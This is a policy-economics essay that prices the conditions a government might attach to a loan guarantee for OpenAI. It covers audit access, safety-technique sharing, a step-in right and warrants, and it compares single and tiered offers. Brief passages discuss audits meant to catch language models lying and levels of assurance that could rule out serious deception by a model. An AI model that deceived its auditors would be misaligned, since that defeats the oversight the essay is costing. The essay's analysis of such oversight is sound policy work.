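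Audit access requires 50 of the company's staff, at $1 million each per year. That is ten more than in the earlier estimate, because the examiners now also check that the developer is sharing its techniques. Over ten years, the staff cost about $320 million in present value. Examiners, computing power and the risk of leaks add $85 million a year, and delaying two releases a year by two weeks each adds another $154 million. In total, audit access costs $289 million a year, or $1.85 billion in present value over the ten years.

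Sharing safety techniques costs $165 million a year and the step-in right $125 million, as before.

The government also asks for ten-year warrants over 0.25 per cent of the company at today's share price. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had wanted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). At that valuation, 0.25 per cent of the shares is worth $3.1 billion. The usual way to value a warrant is the Black–Scholes formula. For a warrant at today's price on a company that pays no dividends, it gives this fraction of the share's value:

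N(d₁) − e^(−rT) × N(d₂), where d₁ = (r + σ²/2) × √T ÷ σ and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

T is the ten-year term, r is an interest rate of 4 per cent, and σ is the volatility of the shares. Volatility is roughly how far the shares move in a typical year, and is 50 per cent here. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With these inputs d₁ is 1.04 and d₂ is −0.54, so the fraction is 0.852 − 0.670 × 0.295, or about 65 per cent. The warrants therefore cost the owners about $2 billion. At the spring valuation they would have cost $1.4 billion. If volatility were only 30 per cent, the fraction would fall to about a half.

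The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving away was worth about $43 billion in the spring and is now worth $62.5 billion, sixteen times as much as the guarantee. For the stake to be a fair price, the government would have to guarantee a loan of about $325 billion on the same terms. Even Nvidia, which has a direct interest in OpenAI's construction, considered guaranteeing only $250 billion. If OpenAI gave up the stake in return for this guarantee, almost all of the payment would be for something else.

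| Item | Cost to the developer | Cost to the public | Effect on rivals | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | None; it gains $3.85 billion | $3.85 billion at fair value | They borrow at higher rates | Perhaps a data centre that nobody would otherwise build |
| Audit access | $1.85 billion | $40 million for ten CAISI supervisors; users wait longer for new models | They win customers during the delays | Early warning of dangerous models and careless practice |
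| Safety sharing | $1.06 billion | $270 million for 20 CAISI staff and a $50 million bonus every other year | They learn methods and hear of incidents sooner | Safer models from several companies |
| Step-in right | $0.80 billion | $1.54 billion, from a 0.2 per cent yearly chance that thieves take the extra copy and do $100 billion of damage | The standby operator may learn secrets | Service continues if the developer fails |
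| Warrants | $2.04 billion | No cash; officials gain a reason to go easy on the developer | They compete with a company the government may part-own | A share of any growth |
| All four conditions | $5.75 billion | $1.85 billion | | |

The developer refuses this package, which costs it $1.9 billion more than the guarantee is worth.

### Making it fit

Warrants are the obvious item to drop. They use up more of the acceptance limit than inspection does, and their price in the table excludes the fear that a government that takes a small stake will later seek a larger one. Without them, the package costs $3.71 billion and the developer comes out $140 million ahead, which is far too thin a margin when most of the inputs are guesses.

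The step-in right needs changing for the public's sake, because the extra copy of the model costs the public almost twice what it costs the developer. If a cloud company that already hosts the model acts as standby operator, the chance of theft falls to 0.02 per cent a year. The public's cost drops to about $150 million, and the developer's to $97 million a year, a present value of $620 million.

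The remaining saving comes from starting inspections earlier. If resident examiners follow a model through training, they might delay each release by one week instead of two, which would cut the cost of audit access to $1.36 billion. The trimmed package would cost $3.04 billion and leave the developer about $800 million better off than if it had refused.

A government could also offer to trade one kind of access for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Queries and computing power mattered more than seeing inside the model when auditors estimated whether it treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one query as the answer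 to another. Auditors trying to catch lies by language models gained most from seeing the first layer beyond the model's output, and little from seeing more. The study used small classifiers and four open language models, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

In this example, such a trade would save the developer only $5 million a year. Giving the examiners a narrower view of the weights would halve the $50 million cost of leaks, but doubling their computing power would add $20 million. The developer might still value the trade if its engineers worry about leaks more than the cost estimate reflects, but the examiners should refuse it for any test meant to catch manipulation.

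They should also be realistic about what the money buys. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance and calls for the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. If the contract obliged the developer to accept those audits whenever they became possible, the developer would have to price an unknown burden. The contract could avoid this by capping the staff time at 50 people a year while leaving the examiners free to choose their methods.

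### How much delay the guarantee can buy

The trimmed package costs $2.55 billion, excluding the cost of delays. The table adds the cost of delaying two releases a year, using two estimates of what a week is worth to the developer.

| Delay to each release | Package cost at $38 million a week | Package cost at $100 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.55 billion | $2.55 billion |
| 1 week | $3.04 billion | $3.83 billion |
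| 2 weeks | $3.53 billion | $5.11 billion |
| 30 days | $4.66 billion | $8.05 billion |
| 90 days | $8.89 billion | $19.05 billion |

At $38 million a week the developer walks away once the delay passes about 2.6 weeks. At $100 million it walks away after one.

The lower figure assumes, as before, that a new model brings in $5 billion a year at a 40 per cent margin. The higher one comes from OpenAI's third quarter, when revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent, or about $13 billion a year. Crediting all of that to new models gives roughly $100 million of profit a week, which is surely too much, since OpenAI was also selling more to businesses for other reasons. Delaying a weak model would cost less, and holding back GPT-6.2 for a fortnight might have cost OpenAI almost nothing. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*,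 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, partly because that model had disappointed people.

The 30 days in the table is the longest review allowed under the June executive order, and an earlier draft allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The 30 days come before the developer shares a model with its trusted partners, so Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the public may wait even longer. If examiners used the full period on every release, this guarantee would not cover the cost of the delay.

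The nearest thing to a real test is the export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable model offline from 12 June to 1 July. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. Its central estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the downside worsened. The chance that Anthropic would list its shares by late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and the pessimistic estimate of its value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of that recovered when the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, and Anthropic went on to list in November at a far higher value than FutureSearch had expected. But they fit Anthropic's warning to investors in its prospectus that similar actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm",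 as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The length of a typical delay may matter less than whether investors can predict the longest one. If open-ended reviews made investors value a $1.25 trillion company 0.1 per cent lower, its owners would lose $1.25 billion, as much as if every release over ten years were delayed by two and a half weeks. A firm deadline for examiners' objections is therefore worth a lot to the developer, and the public gives up little by agreeing to one.

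A developer that expects to refinance early may refuse the deal even if releases go out on time. If it expects to refinance after three years, it values the guarantee at only $1.52 billion. It would refuse the trimmed package if every duty ran for five years, because the package would then cost it $1.84 billion. If inspections ran for five years but the sharing duty and the step-in right ended with the loan, the package would cost $1.49 billion and the developer would narrowly accept.

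### Whether the public comes out ahead

A deal the developer accepts can still be bad for the public. At fair value, the guarantee costs taxpayers $3.85 billion, and running the trimmed conditions costs about $460 million more. Spread over ten years, the total is about $560 million a year. If the accident or theft that the conditions guard against would do $100 billion of damage, the conditions would have to cut its yearly chance by more than half a percentage point to be worth the money. Few people could say with confidence that inspecting one company would do that. If the damage would be $1 trillion, a cut of just over a twentieth of a point would be enough, and the case looks much better.

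If the government is going to give the guarantee anyway, because it wants the data centre or because Congress has already voted for it, the conditions add only $460 million to the public's costs, or $60 million a year. To break even, they need to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by just 0.06 percentage points.

This package is therefore a weak reason to offer a guarantee, but if the government is offering one anyway, there is a strong case for attaching terms. A government that wanted only the inspections could pay the developer for them directly. Even at a generous $1.5 billion, that would be much cheaper than the guarantee, and taxpayers would not have to cover the loan in a slump.

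### Too many aims

American industrial policy has a reputation for pursuing many goals at once. Ezra Klein called this habit "everything-bagel liberalism" in an April 2023 *New York Times* column. One of his examples was the chip subsidy programme, which was meant to get factories built but also asked applicants about childcare, suppliers, the environment and investment in nearby communities. He argued that each request was reasonable, but that together they made it harder to build anything.

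Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, replied that the childcare rule served the main purpose, since the factories would be short of workers unless they recruited more women. The companies also stayed in the program, and by January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed final agreements for most of its grant money. But Intel's agreement came more than two years after Congress passed the law, and it is hard to know how much of that time was due to the extra aims.

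Proposals for AI could easily repeat the pattern. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) wants public support to bring returns that could include cheap computing for universities and start-ups, open standards, access for researchers, safety testing, retraining funds, tools for schools and hospitals, and investment in energy, along with warrants and continuity duties. Any one of these could be worth having, but adding 1 per cent of a large site's computing power, at about $830 million, would bring the trimmed package to $3.87 billion, just past the limit.

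Counting conditions is a poor way to judge overload, though. Monthly reports on water and power cost $6 million, so a dozen such terms would deter a developer less than another two weeks of delay. Klein's criticism applies more strongly to enforcement. Somebody has to check every term, and a company that has delivered the jobs and the scholarships is well placed to ask officials to overlook a missed inspection.

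The package has limited room, so it helps to favor conditions that secure something only the developer can supply. Only OpenAI can grant access to its incident logs, so that access is a stronger candidate for inclusion than retraining, which Congress can fund from taxes.

### Who can afford the conditions

Much of the trimmed package costs the same whatever the size of the loan. Staff, examiners, lawyers, rehearsals and computing power for tests come to about $145 million a year. If the loan saves a developer 3 per cent of the amount borrowed each year, it must borrow at least $4.8 billion to cover these costs. A developer that borrowed $1 billion would save $30 million a year and spend nearly five times that. If the government offered no other package, only the largest borrowers would get cheap credit.

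The conditions do not account for all of that advantage. A guarantee with no conditions would put the developer $600 million a year ahead of its unsubsidised rivals, and the trimmed conditions reduce that lead by $474 million. Dropping the conditions to protect competition would help small developers that want a guarantee, but everyone else would face a better-funded OpenAI.

Lighter duties make sense for small companies whose models are well behind the frontier. But the danger depends on the model, not the company's revenue, so when a small company has a very capable model, the government could keep the same standard and pay the examiners itself.

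Public stakes could also reduce competition. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of Senator Sanders's bill, warns that companies could use the government's board seats to press for rules that keep newcomers out, or to gain an advantage in winning contracts. It also objects to having one owner's representatives on the boards of competing companies, which antitrust law generally forbids individuals to do. Warrants carry no board seat, so the objection applies less to them.

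### When one developer accepts and the others refuse

OpenAI is now the developer most likely to accept. Forlini reports that the company is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, the same amount as the loan in this example, and expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. But it reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is far from desperate. Anthropic and Alphabet could more easily decline. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

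The public would then have examiners at one company out of five. If all five were equally likely to cause a disaster and inspection halved the risk at one, the total risk would fall by a tenth. The company that signs would be the one that most needs the money, and there is no reason to expect it to be the most dangerous.

Signing alone also makes delay more expensive. Some customers who cannot get the developer's new model will buy a rival's, and may stay with the rival. Suppose that half of the $38 million lost each week goes to competitors. If all developers accepted the same delays, the developer would keep that half and could tolerate more than five weeks of delay per release instead of 2.6. Developers could therefore accept a condition together that one of them would refuse alone.

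### One offer or separate deals

This is the best argument for publishing one offer that any developer can sign. The June executive order has that form, since it invites AI developers in general to take part, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). But it offers participants no support in return.

Separate deals let officials ask each company for as much as it can bear and fit the inspections to its models. They are also quicker to start. India may be moving toward such deals. Kalash cites reports that its government could take a small stake in one company, Sarvam AI, in return for public support. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company got good terms because of its project or because officials liked it. American Action Forum expects suppliers to start competing on their relationships with the White House.

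The guarantee is worth at most $1.2 billion to Alphabet, so a single package with terms that Alphabet would accept leaves most of the other developer's limit unused.

The government could avoid this problem by publishing two tiers. In the lower tier, a developer would get faster permits in return for accepting pre-release testing and sharing its test methods and incident reports. Those duties cost about $42 million a year, or about $300 million in present value for a company that borrows as cheaply as Alphabet. A permit that comes six months early is worth between $170 million and $1 billion for each data centre, so faster permits for two sites should be enough to persuade such a company to join. In the upper tier, a developer would also get the loan guarantee and accept the whole trimmed package. Moving to the upper tier would save OpenAI $600 million a year and cost it another $432 million,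 so it would move. Alphabet would save at most $160 million, so it would stay in the lower tier.

This works without either company revealing its finances, because each picks the tier that suits it. But the lower tier must stay modest. If it included a guarantee on even $6 billion of borrowing, OpenAI would do better to choose that tier and avoid the full inspections.

Officials would still have some discretion, for instance over which projects were ready for a permit. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists a change in the government's view of the company as a risk of selling to public agencies. A developer facing that risk would gain little from published terms if officials could refuse to sign, so the law that creates the offer should require them to accept any developer that meets the terms.
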